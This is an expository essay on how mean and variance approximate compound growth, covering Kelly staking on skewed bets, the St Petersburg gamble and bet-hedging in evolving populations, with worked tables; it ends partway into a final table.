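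Errors are larger for annual returns. In *On the Relationship between Arithmetic and Geometric Returns*, Mindlin (2011) tested four formulas on annual data for 17 countries from 1900 to 2005. The table shows inflation-adjusted returns on shares for five of those countries, in per cent a year.

| Country | Arithmetic mean | σ | Actual compound growth | Mean minus half the variance | Latané's formula | Lognormal formula |
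|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.50 | 20.19 | 6.52 | 6.46 | 6.60 | 6.67 |
| Ireland | 7.02 | 22.10 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.71 | 4.81 |
| Norway | 7.08 | 26.96 | 4.28 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.84 |
| Germany (without 1922–23) | 8.21 | 32.53 | 3.09 | 2.92 | 3.20 | 3.63 |
| Japan | 9.26 | 30.05 | 4.51 | 4.74 | 5.05 | 5.35 |

Mindlin also looked at how far shares outperformed government bills and bonds, and included two world averages, for a total of 57 series. Subtracting half the variance gave the worst estimate in 47 of them and was too low in 56. The largest shortfall was 1.39 points, for Japanese shares relative to bonds. This popular version of the half-variance rule overstates how much variance reduces growth when the mean growth factor is above 1, because it doesn't divide by the mean. Dividing by the mean raises the estimate for Norway from 3.45% to 3.69%.

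The lognormal formula, which is exact when growth factors are lognormal, was the best of the four in 36 series. It did badly for German and Japanese real returns, with estimates 0.54 and 0.84 points too high. Mindlin explains that if a pension fund's formula consistently underestimates growth, the fund will take on unnecessary risk to reach the compound return it needs.

Markowitz tested six formulas on asset classes and on twentieth-century share returns in *Mean-Variance Approximations to the Geometric Mean* (2012). Three, including Estrada's, did well even for the extreme real returns of German and Japanese shares. A quadratic centred on a return of zero instead of the mean return did not do well. The German and Japanese results are reassuring because the logarithm falls without limit as a loss approaches 100%. But long records leave out some of the worst cases. Mindlin's 17 countries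 don't include Russia or China, where revolutions wiped out shareholders.

### Ranking investments and choosing portfolios

Mean and variance are better at ranking national markets by growth than at estimating that growth. Ranking the 17 countries by the arithmetic mean of their inflation-adjusted returns puts 25 of the 136 pairs in the wrong order. Subtracting half the variance from the mean leaves only three pairs wrong: Sweden and Australia, Ireland and Japan, and Norway and Spain. The estimates were too low for almost every country, but this hardly affects the order.

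In the same data, the country with the higher standard deviation never grew faster unless it also had the higher arithmetic mean. This holds for all 408 pairs of countries across the three kinds of return. Including the world averages adds one small exception. Danish shares had a lower mean real return than shares in the world outside the United States (6.91% against 7.02%) and a higher standard deviation (20.26% against 19.79%), but grew slightly faster (5.25% a year against 5.23%).

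Ranking is harder for an investor who divides money among many assets, because many possible portfolios are almost equally good. In *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* (1983), Lawrence Pulley used ten samples of 25 US shares to compare portfolios that maximise expected log utility with portfolios chosen by suitable mean–variance formulas. He reported that the approximations were very good in every case and that many of the portfolios were virtually identical.

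Estrada contrasts this with a 1981 study by Robert Grauer, which found that growth-maximising portfolios rarely matched those with the highest Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation). But maximising the Sharpe ratio is a different aim. Estrada's own growth-maximising portfolio of developed markets in June 2008 held five markets and had a monthly standard deviation of 7.1%, while the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio held eleven and had a standard deviation of 4.4%. Estrada calculated both from means and variances, so the difference comes from the aims and doesn't show that the approximation failed.

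Choosing the worse of two nearly equal portfolios costs an investor little. The economist Paul Samuelson suggested measuring this cost as the sum an investor loses by using the mean-variance approximation. Kritzman reports a 2003 calculation for a mixture of US and foreign shares, bonds, private equity and property. For a log-utility investor with $100 million, the cost was $50 a month, or 0.0006% of the investment a year.

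A recent test also supports mean and variance. In *Expected Utility Maximization and the Optimal Portfolio of Risky Assets*, Whelan (2026) derives a formula for the best portfolio by approximating utility with a quadratic around the wealth a safe investment would leave. The test uses US monthly returns from July 1926 to February 2026 on shares and government bonds, and on ten industry portfolios. For a range of power utility functions, the formula captured at least 95% of the gain that a numerical search achieved over an equally weighted portfolio. Fourth-order terms changed the portfolios only modestly. These conditions favour the approximation, since the assets are already diversified and the periods are short.

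### Predicting future growth

Most of these tests calculate the mean, variance and actual growth rate from the same returns, so they show how well the formulas work when the mean and variance are known. An investor has to estimate both for the future, which adds a much larger error.

Estrada chose growth-maximising portfolios using data up to June 1998 and followed them for ten years. Past returns implied growth of 19.7% a year for the portfolio of developed markets, but it grew by 9.6%. For emerging markets the figures were 46.9% and 15.5%, and for asset classes 19.3% and 2.8%. These shortfalls of 10 to 31 percentage points a year are far larger than any error from leaving out skewness. The portfolios with the highest Sharpe ratios also fell far short. Choosing the portfolio that did best on past data favours markets that had been lucky, so some shortfall was likely.

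### Where mean and variance fail

Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, reviews half a century of studies and finds that they generally support the approximations, with some caveats. One is that the approximations can do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, as Grauer showed in 1986. An investor who borrows twice their own wealth to buy shares loses 60%, before interest, if the shares fall 20%. The logarithm of the remaining 40% is −0.916, but the two-term estimate is −0.78.

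Markowitz dismisses Loistl's criticism of truncated series because, he says, Loistl mistakenly entered a 30% gain as 30 instead of 0.3. That mistake would put almost any return far outside the range where the series converges. We can therefore learn little about ordinary shares from Loistl's numbers, but the series does diverge for investments that can multiply several times over.

The half-variance rule can fail badly for venture-like investments. Suppose one returns 20 times the money with probability 10% and 0.3 times otherwise. Its mean is 2.27 and its standard deviation is 5.91. The rule gives a growth factor of −5.4, which is impossible, while the true geometric mean is 0.457. The rule gives a negative answer whenever σ is more than about 1.41 times the mean. If an investor divides the money equally among 20 independent ventures of this kind each round, the geometric mean is 1.79 and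 the rule gives 1.89, about 5% too high.

Mean–variance estimates also work better for options held in combination. Walter Hlawitschka's 1994 study, which Markowitz cites, found that they did quite well for portfolios of ten call options with 10% of the money in Treasury securities.

Even a small error can matter when the choice is close. Suppose an option returns five times its price with probability 24% and nothing otherwise. Putting all one's wealth into it leads to ruin. Putting in a tenth and keeping the rest in cash multiplies wealth by 1.4 or 0.9, which is well within the range where mean and variance work. The half-variance rule gives this stake a growth factor of 0.998, which is worse than the factor of 1 for cash. The true geometric mean is 1.0007, so the stake actually grows slightly faster than cash.

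## How much should a growth maximiser stake on a skewed bet?

Whether a bet speeds up growth depends on the share of wealth staked. The option that returns five times its price with probability 24%, and nothing otherwise, eventually ruins anyone who keeps staking everything on it, but speeds up growth for anyone who stakes 5%. For small bets, the best share to stake is roughly the mean return divided by the variance. Positive skewness raises the best stake above this estimate, and negative skewness lowers it.

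### Two outcomes

The return r on a bet is its growth factor minus 1, or the profit per dollar staked. Someone who stakes a fraction f of their wealth and keeps the rest in cash multiplies their wealth by 1 + f·r. Their long-run growth rate is

g(f) = E[ln(1 + f·r)],

and the Kelly stake f* is the value of f that makes g largest.

Suppose a bet gains b per dollar with probability p and loses a per dollar with probability q = 1 − p. Then g(f) = p·ln(1 + fb) + q·ln(1 − fa), and its slope is pb/(1 + fb) − qa/(1 − fa). The slope is zero at

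f* = p/a − q/b = (pb − qa)/(ab).

The numerator is the mean return. Lototsky and Pollok (2020), in *Kelly Criterion*, derive this formula and point out that it can give a stake above 1. For an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 10%, f* = 4, so a growth maximiser would borrow three times their wealth to take the bet.

In most gambling a losing bettor loses the whole stake, so a = 1 and the Kelly stake is the mean return divided by b. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, call this edge over odds, where the edge is the mean return and the odds are b to 1. At even money the formula reduces to p − q, the stake Kelly found for the gambler with a private wire. The option has odds of 4 to 1 and an edge of 0.2, so its Kelly stake is 5%. Wealth grows by 0.48% a round at that stake and by 0.07% at a stake of 10%, and it shrinks at stakes above 10.4%.

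### The growth curve

The same pattern holds for any bet with a positive mean return. Write m for the mean return and σ for its standard deviation. For small stakes, the first two terms of the series for the logarithm give

g(f) ≈ f·m − f²σ²/2.

The mean raises growth in proportion to the stake, and the variance lowers it in proportion to the stake squared. A small enough stake therefore increases growth, however large the variance is. Growth peaks at f* ≈ m/σ², where it equals m²/(2σ²), and falls back to zero at twice that stake.

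Ziemba and MacLean give the example of a card-counting blackjack player who has, on average, a 51% chance of winning each hand at even money. The Kelly stake is 2% of wealth.

| Stake | Typical value of $1 after 1,000 hands | Chance of doubling wealth before halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.16 | 89% |
| 2% | $1.22 | 67% |
| 3% | $1.16 | 56% |
| 4% | $1.00 | 50% |
| 6% | $0.55 | 44% |

Stakes of 1% and 3% give the same growth, but a player who stakes 3% is much more likely to lose half their money at some point. Staking more than the Kelly stake reduces both growth and safety, so Ziemba and MacLean advise never doing it. A player who stakes less gives up some growth for safety, which can be a sensible trade over a limited number of hands.

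Because the stake is proportional to the estimated mean, overestimating the mean reduces growth more than underestimating it by the same factor. An investor who estimates the mean at half its true value stakes half the Kelly amount and still gets three quarters of the maximum growth, while one who estimates it at twice its true value stakes double the Kelly amount and gets no growth. Estimates from past returns are often too high by this much, as in Estrada's portfolios.

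### How skewness changes the stake

The rule m/σ² ignores skewness. To include it, take the exact slope of the growth curve, E[r/(1 + f·r)], and expand 1/(1 + f·r) as 1 − f·r + f²r² − … Keeping three terms and setting the slope to zero gives

E[r] − f·E[r²] + f²·E[r³] = 0.

A positive third moment raises the slope, so growth peaks at a larger stake. The three bets in the table have the left-skewed, symmetric and right-skewed shapes used earlier. Each has a mean return of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the rule m/σ² gives a stake of 0.1 for all three. The left-skewed bet can lose 2.9 times the amount staked, as can happen to people who sell options.

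| Bet | Gain per dollar | Loss per dollar | Kelly stake | Growth rate at that stake | Stake where growth returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-skewed | 3.1 (10%) | 0.233 (90%) | 0.138 | 0.00616 | 0.307 |
| Symmetric | 1.1 (50%) | 0.9 (50%) | 0.101 | 0.00503 | 0.202 |
| Left-skewed | 0.433 (90%) | 2.9 (10%) | 0.080 | 0.00427 | 0.147 |

The growth maximiser stakes over 70% more on the right-skewed bet than on the left-skewed one, though both have the same mean and variance. The left-skewed bet also leaves less room for overstaking, since its growth falls to zero at 1.85 times the Kelly stake, compared with 2.2 times for the right-skewed bet.

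The three-term equation gives 0.083 for the left-skewed bet and 0.102 for the symmetric one, both close to the exact stakes. It has no solution for the right-skewed bet because the cubic estimate of growth keeps rising with the stake, much as the cubic approximation turned upwards in σ. The equation has a solution only if 4·E[r]·E[r³] is no greater than the square of E[r²].

An exact formula avoids this difficulty for bets with two outcomes. The distances of the two outcomes from the mean are b − m and a + m. Their product is σ² and their difference is Sσ. Substituting these into f* = m/(ab) gives

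f* = (m/σ²) / (1 − Sθ − θ²), with θ = m/σ.

The ratio θ is the mean return divided by the standard deviation. When θ is small, the stake is about (m/σ²)(1 + Sθ), so with θ = 0.1 each unit of skewness changes the stake by about a tenth. The approximation also holds for other small bets with moderate higher moments.

The best possible growth rate depends on the same two numbers. Put f = m/σ² into the cubic estimate f·m − f²σ²/2 + f³m₃/3. This stake is slightly wrong, but the growth curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the error in the stake hardly affects growth. The result is

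best growth ≈ θ²/2 + Sθ³/3.

For the three bets this gives 0.00589, 0.00500 and 0.00411, against exact values of 0.00616, 0.00503 and 0.00427. The skewness term is 2Sθ/3 times the first term, so it changes growth by 18% here. With a skewness of −0.5, more typical of a share index, it would change growth by about 3%.

Options are much more skewed. A trade with a mean return of 25.3% and a standard deviation of 201% has a θ of 0.126, and m/σ² gives a stake of 6.3%. The table shows how the best stake depends on skewness if the trade has two outcomes.

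| Skewness | Kelly stake | Three-term equation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| −2 | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| +2 | 8.6% | no solution |
| +4 | 13.0% | no solution |

Option buyers usually have right-skewed returns, and sellers have left-skewed ones. A trader who expects the same mean and variance from buying as from selling should therefore stake more when buying than when selling.

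### Does the Kelly stake penalise long odds?

Moontower's *Kelly Math Weirdness* concludes that the Kelly criterion favours high win rates and is biased towards negative skewness. It compares a 10% chance of winning at 10 to 1 with a 90% chance of gaining 22%. Both have an edge of about 0.1, but the Kelly stake is 1% for the first and 45% for the second. The stakes also differ in less extreme bets, such as a 40% chance at 2 to 1 and a 60% chance at even money, which both have an edge of 0.2 but have stakes of 10% and 20%.

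| Bet | Edge | Variance | S | Edge ÷ variance | Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance at 10 to 1 | 0.1 | 10.89 | +2.67 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 90% chance of gaining 22% | 0.1 | 0.134 | −2.67 | 74% | 45% |
| 40% chance at 2 to 1 | 0.2 | 2.16 | +0.41 | 9.3% | 10% |
| 60% chance at even money | 0.2 | 0.96 | −0.41 | 20.8% | 20% |

The two bets have equal edges, but the bet at 10 to 1 has 81 times the variance of the 90% bet, which alone would make its stake 81 times smaller. It is only 45 times smaller because positive skewness raises the stake on the 10-to-1 bet and negative skewness cuts the stake on the 90% bet from 74% to 45%. Skewness moves the stakes in the opposite direction to the one Moontower describes, but variance matters far more in these comparisons. When the mean and variance are equal, as in the three bets above, the right-skewed bet gets the largest stake.

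*The Capital Growth Theory of Investment Part I* observes that the size of the wager depends more on the chance of losing than on the edge. For example, when a losing bettor forfeits the whole stake, the Kelly fraction f* is the edge divided by the odds. A Kelly bettor with an edge of 0.2 therefore stands to win 20% of their wealth whatever the odds, staking 20% at even money but only 10% at 2 to 1.

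Kelly showed that if the track takes no cut, a gambler should divide all their money among the horses in proportion to each horse's chance of winning, so that "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets". The 2-to-1 bet can be treated as a race between a long shot, which has a 40% chance and pays 3 times the money staked, and a favourite, which has a 60% chance and pays 1.5 times. A gambler who puts 40% on the long shot and 60% on the favourite ends with either 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 or 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times their starting wealth. Staking 10% on the long shot and keeping 90% in cash gives the same results. The odds still affect how fast the gambler's wealth grows, and growth is zero only when the odds match the true chances.

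### The St Petersburg gamble at any price

In the St Petersburg gamble, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads, then pays Paul one ducat, doubled for each earlier toss. If variance alone could rule out a bet, it would rule out this one. The mean and variance are both infinite, so m/σ² is undefined.

Bernoulli's price of a few ducats is for a whole ticket. Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, notes that Peters gets the same price from a calculation based on growth over time. But a buyer who can choose how much to stake faces a different problem. If a ticket costs c ducats and pays X, a buyer who spends a fraction f of their wealth on tickets, all settled by the same throws, multiplies their wealth by 1 − f + f·X/c.

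Györfi and Kevei, in *St. Petersburg portfolio games*, show that a growth maximiser should stake something if and only if the expected payoff is at least the price. At f = 0, where f is the fraction of wealth staked, the slope of the growth curve is E[X]/c − 1, where X is the payoff and c is the price. The St. Petersburg gamble has an infinite expected payoff, so the slope is infinite at every price, and a growth maximiser buys some of the gamble however much it costs. Ziemba and MacLean credit this result to *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, a 1980 paper by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, and add that the stake shrinks as the price rises.

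It shrinks very fast. The best stake solves E[1/(1 − f + f·X/c)] = 1, which gives the following values.

| Price of a ticket | Kelly stake |
|---|---|
| 1.5 ducats or less | all wealth |
| 2 ducats | 38.5% |
| 4 ducats | 2.5% |
| 10 ducats | 1 part in 74,000 |
| 20 ducats | 1 part in 39 billion |

When the price is already high, raising it by one ducat cuts the growth-maximising stake to just over a quarter of its previous size. At Nicolas Bernoulli's price of twenty ducats, someone with a fortune of 39 billion ducats should spend one ducat on the gamble. The growth-maximising stake is therefore never zero, but at that price it is so small that betting it is almost the same as refusing the gamble.

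Györfi and Kevei study the gamble when it is priced at the equivalent of two ducats. Half the time it returns half the stake, a quarter of the time it returns the stake, and otherwise it returns 2, 4, 8 or more times the stake. Staking all of one's wealth each round gives a long-run growth rate of zero, the same as holding cash. Staking 38.5% and keeping the rest in cash makes wealth grow by 10.9% a round. With two independent gambles of this kind, the best plan is to stake 36.4% on each, which gives growth of 22% a round. With three or more, the best plan is to divide everything equally among them and hold no cash.

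Infinite variance does little harm here because the extreme outcomes are all gains, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Lototsky and Pollok describe a continuous bet whose mean return is also infinite. Staking everything on it gives a growth rate of zero, but at the Kelly stake of exactly one half, wealth typically doubles every round.

In reply to economists who use the paradox to argue against log utility, Thorp (1975) says it cannot arise in practice because every real payoff has a limit. The limit changes how much a growth maximiser should stake. If Peter can pay at most 2³⁰ ducats, a little over a billion, the expected payoff is 16 ducats, so a growth maximiser would stake nothing on a ticket costing 20.

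### Stakes set from the wrong distribution

Someone who knows only the mean and variance of a small bet loses little growth by staking m/σ². In the table of three bets, this rule gives a stake of 0.1 for both skewed bets, while the best stake is 0.080 for the left-skewed bet and 0.138 for the right-skewed one. The rule still achieves 92% and 93% of the best growth, respectively. The losses grow with θ and with skewness, and with enough negative skewness the rule leads to bankruptcy.

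Suppose a trader sells options that gain 10% of the stake in 99% of rounds and lose three times the stake in the remaining 1%. The mean return is 0.069 and the variance is 0.095, so the rule m/σ² gives a stake of 73% of wealth. The first bad round would then cost the trader 2.2 times their wealth. The Kelly stake is 23%, and a bad round leaves them with 31% of their wealth. The skewness is −9.8, far too large for a rule that uses only the mean and variance.

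*Sizing the Risk* (2025), a paper on selling put options on share indices, warns that positions of the wrong size can lead to catastrophic losses even when a strategy has a positive expected return. *Leverage and Uncertainty* (2016) reaches a similar result for investors in general. It derives a correction for a fat tail of losses, which lowers both the Kelly stake and the growth rate.

The rule can also fail for a bet with a low chance of loss and a very high mean. Ziemba and MacLean describe fund manager Mohnish Pabrai's investment in Stewart Enterprises. Over two years, the money would at least double with probability 80%, break even with probability 19%, and be lost with probability 1%. The mean return is 0.79 and the variance 0.19, so m/σ² gives a stake of 4.25 times wealth, while the Kelly stake is 97.5% of wealth. Pabrai invested 10%, which Ziemba and MacLean attribute partly to other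 opportunities and the risk that he had miscalculated the probabilities.

For normally distributed returns, *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (2018) recommends a stake of m/(m² + σ²), which is more cautious than the usual m/σ². For Pabrai's bet this gives 97.5%, which is exactly right because the returns are −1, 0 or +1. For the symmetric bet with σ = 1 it gives 0.099, which is further from the true 0.101 than the usual 0.1. For bets without skewness, including the fourth moment gives a stake of about (m/σ²)(1 + (2 − K)θ²), where θ = m/σ and K is the kurtosis. A coin has K = 1, so its stake should be slightly above m/σ². The normal distribution has K = 3, so the more cautious formula is about right.

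A normal distribution has no lower limit, so it allows losses of more than 100%. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) proves that the long-run growth rate is minus infinity for any stake with any chance of losing more than all one's wealth. Strictly, a growth maximiser would stake nothing on a normally distributed return. The rule m/σ² still gives a positive stake because it replaces the logarithm with a quadratic, which stays finite when wealth falls below zero.

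Trading more often makes m/σ² more accurate, but only if each return becomes small. Lototsky and Pollok divide a period into n rounds, each with an even chance of a return of m/n + σ/√n or m/n − σ/√n. The Kelly stake is then m/(σ² − m²/n), which approaches m/σ² as n grows. If prices sometimes jump, shorter rounds do not make the jumps smaller. Lototsky and Pollok's growth formula for this case keeps the full logarithm for the jumps and uses the mean and variance only for the continuous part. Even an investor who trades every second therefore has to allow for the skewness that sudden crashes produce.

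### Is the Kelly criterion right only for log-normal returns?

All these errors come from approximating the growth rate. Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, makes the stronger claim that maximising the expected logarithm gives the highest average growth only if returns are log-normal. For other returns, according to Cherubini, an investor's wealth would grow faster with a stake smaller than the Kelly stake.

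The argument uses a random clock. In each period, the logarithm of the growth factor is a normal variable multiplied by the amount of trading time that passes, which is random and averages 1. If trading time follows a gamma distribution, this gives the Variance Gamma model, a common alternative to log-normal prices. Cherubini averages wealth over all the possible clocks, then converts the result back into a growth rate. For a bet with growth factor R, the quantity to maximise becomes

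E[(R^(−v) − 1)/(−v)],

where v is the variance of the clock. When v is zero, this is the expected logarithm. Cherubini applies it to a stock-market example with a Kelly stake of 63.5%. With published estimates of v between 0.38 and 0.73, the recommended stake falls to between 37% and 46%, and the stake at which growth returns to zero falls from 117% to between 73% and 89%.

The law of large numbers contradicts the claim, because it makes E[ln(1 + f·r)] the long-run growth rate whatever the shape of the distribution. Lototsky and Pollok's proof requires only that returns are independent, share one distribution and never lose more than the stake, and that the expected absolute value of ln(1 + r) is finite. Variance Gamma returns meet these conditions. Finkelstein and Whitley's *Optimal Strategies for Repeated Games* had already extended the results of Kelly and the statistician Leo Breiman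 to arbitrary random variables with finite expectations. Returns don't have to be independent either, since Cover's *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory* describes a 1988 proof with Paul Algoet that covers any stationary market. There, the best investor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth given everything that has happened so far.

Cherubini's own equations lead to the same conclusion. They give log wealth after N rounds as the average of the normal variables multiplied by the total trading time. Since trading time averages 1 per round, the total divided by N approaches 1, so variation in trading time has no effect on long-run growth. It has an effect when we average over possible sequences of trading times, but that average covers many possible investors, and a single investor meets only one sequence.

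In Cherubini's coin example, a gambler has a 53% chance of winning each toss at even money, so the Kelly stake is 6%. With v = 0.5, Cherubini's Variance Gamma formula is largest at a stake of 4%. But the long-run growth rate is 0.00180 per toss at 6% and only 0.00160 at 4%. After 1,000 tosses, $1 typically becomes $6.06 at the Kelly stake and $4.96 at 4%.

Lototsky and Pollok also consider a clock so erratic that trading time never settles to an average rate. Growth is then random even in the long run, because the number of bets is unpredictable. But the same stake, m/σ² in their example, gives the highest growth for every possible clock.

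Cherubini maximises the expected value of a power utility function with a relative risk aversion of 1 + v, compared with 1 for log utility. For small bets, this means staking about 1/(1 + v) of the Kelly amount. Dividing 63.5% by 1.38 and 1.73 gives 46% and 37%, almost exactly the stakes in Cherubini's table. These stakes suit an investor who is more risk-averse than a log bettor and accepts slower growth to reduce risk.

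## Does the advice hold when risks are independent, long-lasting or only loosely tied to growth?

The geometric mean gives long-run growth when everything that multiplies has the same luck in each round. This holds for an investor who puts all their money into one gamble and for annual plants that share the same weather. The same gamble leads to a different growth rate in populations where each member takes its own chances or offspring inherit their parents' luck.

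The table compares three ways a population of one million could face a gamble that multiplies numbers by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Each member's odds are the same in all three.

| Who draws the growth factor | Typical total after 20 rounds | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| One draw for everybody, repeated each round | 56,000 | 0.866 |
| A separate draw for each member, repeated each round | 1 million | 1 |
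| One draw for each founder, which all its descendants keep | 1.66 billion | 1.5 |

When everybody shares a draw, the whole population halves or grows by half, and the typical total shrinks at the geometric mean, a factor of about 0.87 a round. With separate draws, about half the members do well and half do badly in every round, so the total changes at the arithmetic mean, which is 1, and stays nearly constant. When draws are inherited, the unlucky half of the lineages soon dwindles to almost nothing. After 20 rounds nearly everyone belongs to a lucky lineage, and the total grows by a factor of almost 1.5 a round.

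### Shared and independent risk

The variance that slows a group's growth is the variance of its average growth factor. This depends on how closely the fortunes of its members are linked. Suppose each of n members has a growth factor with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' factors in the same round. The variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

The second term vanishes as the group gets larger, leaving ρσ². Starrfelt and Kokko put this into the half-variance rule, which gives

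G ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ).

For the gamble above, where μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formula gives 0.875 when ρ is 1, 0.969 when ρ is 0.25, and 1 when ρ is 0.

Starrfelt and Kokko use the example of a mother who lays two eggs, either in one nest or in two. Each nest has an even chance of flooding, which kills all the eggs in it. She can expect one surviving offspring either way, but the number varies less with two nests. If nests flood independently and the population is large, this lower variance makes almost no difference to growth, because the losses of some one-nest mothers balance the successes of others. One nest is then the better choice if building a second reduces a mother's expected number of offspring even slightly.

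The formula also shows how the two kinds of bet-hedging differ. A generalist lowers σ², while a genotype that produces a mixture of specialists mainly lowers ρ. In one version of the rainfall example, members of the mixed genotype have a slightly higher individual variance than wet-year specialists (0.043 against 0.040), but the correlation between two of them is 0.2, compared with 1 for the wet-year specialists.

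That version comes from Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, which combines two results that the geneticist John Gillespie published in the 1970s. When means are close to 1, selection favours the genotype with the higher μ − σ²/2 if all its members share their luck. If their luck is independent, it favours the genotype with the higher μ − σ²/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 100, the gamble above costs 0.125 as a shared risk but only 0.0025 as an independent one. From the probability that a single mutant's descendants take over, Schreiber derives a measure that covers both cases and everything between them:

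μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

In Schreiber's example with 500 plants, the wet-year specialist has a mean fitness of 0.8 and the mixed genotype 0.794. The mixed genotype does better only if the correlation between the weather that two plants experience is above about 0.4. The threshold is higher in smaller populations, and by the same formula it is about 0.53 with ten plants.

Frank warns that "the simple geometric mean slogan misleads as often as it helps". In one example, an animal can get food in two ways, with independent returns that average 1 and 0.98 and each have a variance of 0.1. Splitting its effort 60:40 gives the animal a geometric mean of about 0.966, against 0.95 for using only the method with the higher average. But if many animals of the same type forage independently, the type's growth depends almost entirely on the arithmetic mean, so the type does best when its members use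 only the method with the higher average.

Independent risk can matter in a large population if competition is local. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, model a network in which one individual dies at a time and its neighbours compete for the vacant place. A neighbour's chance of winning is its share of the group's total fitness. This share is a concave function of the neighbour's own fitness, so variation in that fitness lowers its average chance of winning.

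Suppose one neighbour has a constant fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The steady neighbour wins 53.3% of the time. With ten neighbours of each type and independent luck, the steady type wins only 50.3% of the time, because the variable neighbours' good and bad luck mostly averages out. The size of the competing group therefore matters more than the size of the whole population. If all the variable neighbours share their luck, however, the steady type wins 53.3% of the time whatever the size of the group.

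Overton and Sharkey developed the model partly because biologists had reported apparent bet-hedging against independent risks, which standard theory ruled out except in very small populations. Female sierra dome spiders, for example, mate first with the winner of a fight between males and then with other males at random, which could protect them if all the males in the fight were weak.

### Risks that last

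Independent luck averages out only if it changes often. Suppose that each member of the opening population keeps its factor for k rounds and passes it to its descendants, after which everybody draws again. Over those k rounds the total multiplies by the average of 0.5^k and 1.5^k, so growth per round is

[(0.5^k + 1.5^k)/2]^(1/k).

If each lineage keeps its growth factor for k periods before drawing again, the population's growth factor per period is 1 when k is 1, 1.118 when k is 2, 1.307 when k is 5 and 1.40 when k is 10. It approaches 1.5 as k increases, because lineages with the high factor multiply for longer before the next draw and make up a growing share of the population.

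Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, work this out for a population in which births happen continuously. Each individual has a birth rate that its offspring inherit, and from time to time individuals independently redraw their rates. If individuals redraw at a rate λ, and birth rate x_k comes up with probability q_k, the growth rate before deaths is the solution x* of

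x* = λ · Σ q_k x_k/(λ + x* − x_k)

that lies above the average birth rate and above the highest birth rate minus λ. It is always below the highest birth rate. Their main example is a lottery that gives a birth rate of 5% a year with probability 10% and zero otherwise, so the average is 0.5%.

| Average time between redraws | Share of population with the 5% rate | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.5% | 0.52% |
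| 5 years | 13% | 0.64% |
| 20 years | 32% | 1.6% |
| 100 years | 82% | 4.1% |

In this model, the population grows at the average birth rate of 0.5% whether risk is shared or independent. Birth rates measure growth on a logarithmic scale, so under shared risk the long-run growth rate is the average of the birth rates over time. Inherited risk produces faster growth than either. Heller and Robson also prove that a mean-preserving spread of inherited birth rates always increases growth, whereas a mean-preserving spread of a shared growth factor lowers it. In their terms, "horizontal" correlation, between members of the same generation, lowers growth, and "vertical" correlation, between parents and offspring, raises it.

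Inherited risk makes rare large gains especially valuable, because the growth rate is above the highest birth rate minus λ, however unlikely that birth rate is. Heller and Robson assume that people choose between lotteries over consumption and that births rise with consumption at a diminishing rate. Suppose the birth rate is 2% times the square root of consumption, and that people redraw every 20 years on average. A certain consumption of 1 gives growth of 2%, and an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 gives 1.98%. But a 1% chance of 16, with 0.85 otherwise, gives 3.2%, even though its mean consumption is also 1 and its average birth rate is only 1.9%.

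Selection in such a population would produce people who refuse most fair gambles but accept very right-skewed ones. Heller and Robson suggest this could explain why otherwise cautious people buy lottery tickets. They support the idea with theory and simulations but don't test it against the choices people make.

The result also depends on spreading the risk over many families. If all members of a dynasty redraw their birth rate together and nobody moves between dynasties, the members share the same risk. Heller and Robson give an example in which the birth rate is 0% or 2% with equal chance, the death rate is 1.4%, and dynasties redraw every 50 years on average. Each dynasty shrinks by 0.4% a year in the long run, but a population with infinitely many dynasties would grow by 0.014% a year. With a finite number, the population ends up concentrated in a few lucky dynasties and dies out when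 their birth rates fall.

Migration can keep a population from dying out. Heller and Robson simulated 3,000 people in 300 dynasties. When people rarely moved between dynasties, the population typically grew for a few thousand years and then died out. When people moved at least a quarter as often as dynasties drew new outcomes, growth was close to the prediction for an infinite population.

### Payoffs that only influence growth

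In the examples so far, a growth factor of 1.5 means 1.5 times as many descendants. Food, territory and social rank affect reproduction less directly. For example, doubling an animal's food rarely doubles its offspring. Variation in these payoffs can therefore affect long-run growth differently from variation in the growth factor itself.

The main model in *Navigating Uncertainty* is of this kind. The population has a fixed size N and starts with one mutant and N − 1 residents. The environment switches at random between a bad state, in which mutants have a low payoff, and a good state, in which they have a high payoff. Residents always have a payoff of 0.

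At each step, the model picks one individual to reproduce and another to die. If one is a mutant and the other a resident, the replacement happens with a probability that depends on the difference in payoffs. When the mutant's payoff is a, a mutant replaces a resident with probability

g(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−βa)),

and a resident replaces a mutant with probability 1 − g(a). The parameter β, which is 1 in all the examples here, sets the strength of selection. The curve is S-shaped. It is 0.5 when the payoffs are equal, and levels off near 0 for very low payoffs and near 1 for very high ones. Eventually the mutants either die out or take over the population. If the payoffs are always equal, a single mutant has a 1 in N chance of taking over.

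If the environment switches very fast, only ḡ, the average of g across the two states, matters. The mutant's chance of taking over is then (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^N), where γ = (1 − ḡ)/ḡ. If the environment switches so slowly that it stays the same until the contest is over, the chance is a weighted average of the chances in the two states. The table gives both results for N = 50, where a neutral mutant has a 2% chance.

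| Mutant's payoffs | Mean payoff | ḡ | Chance with fast switching | Chance with slow switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
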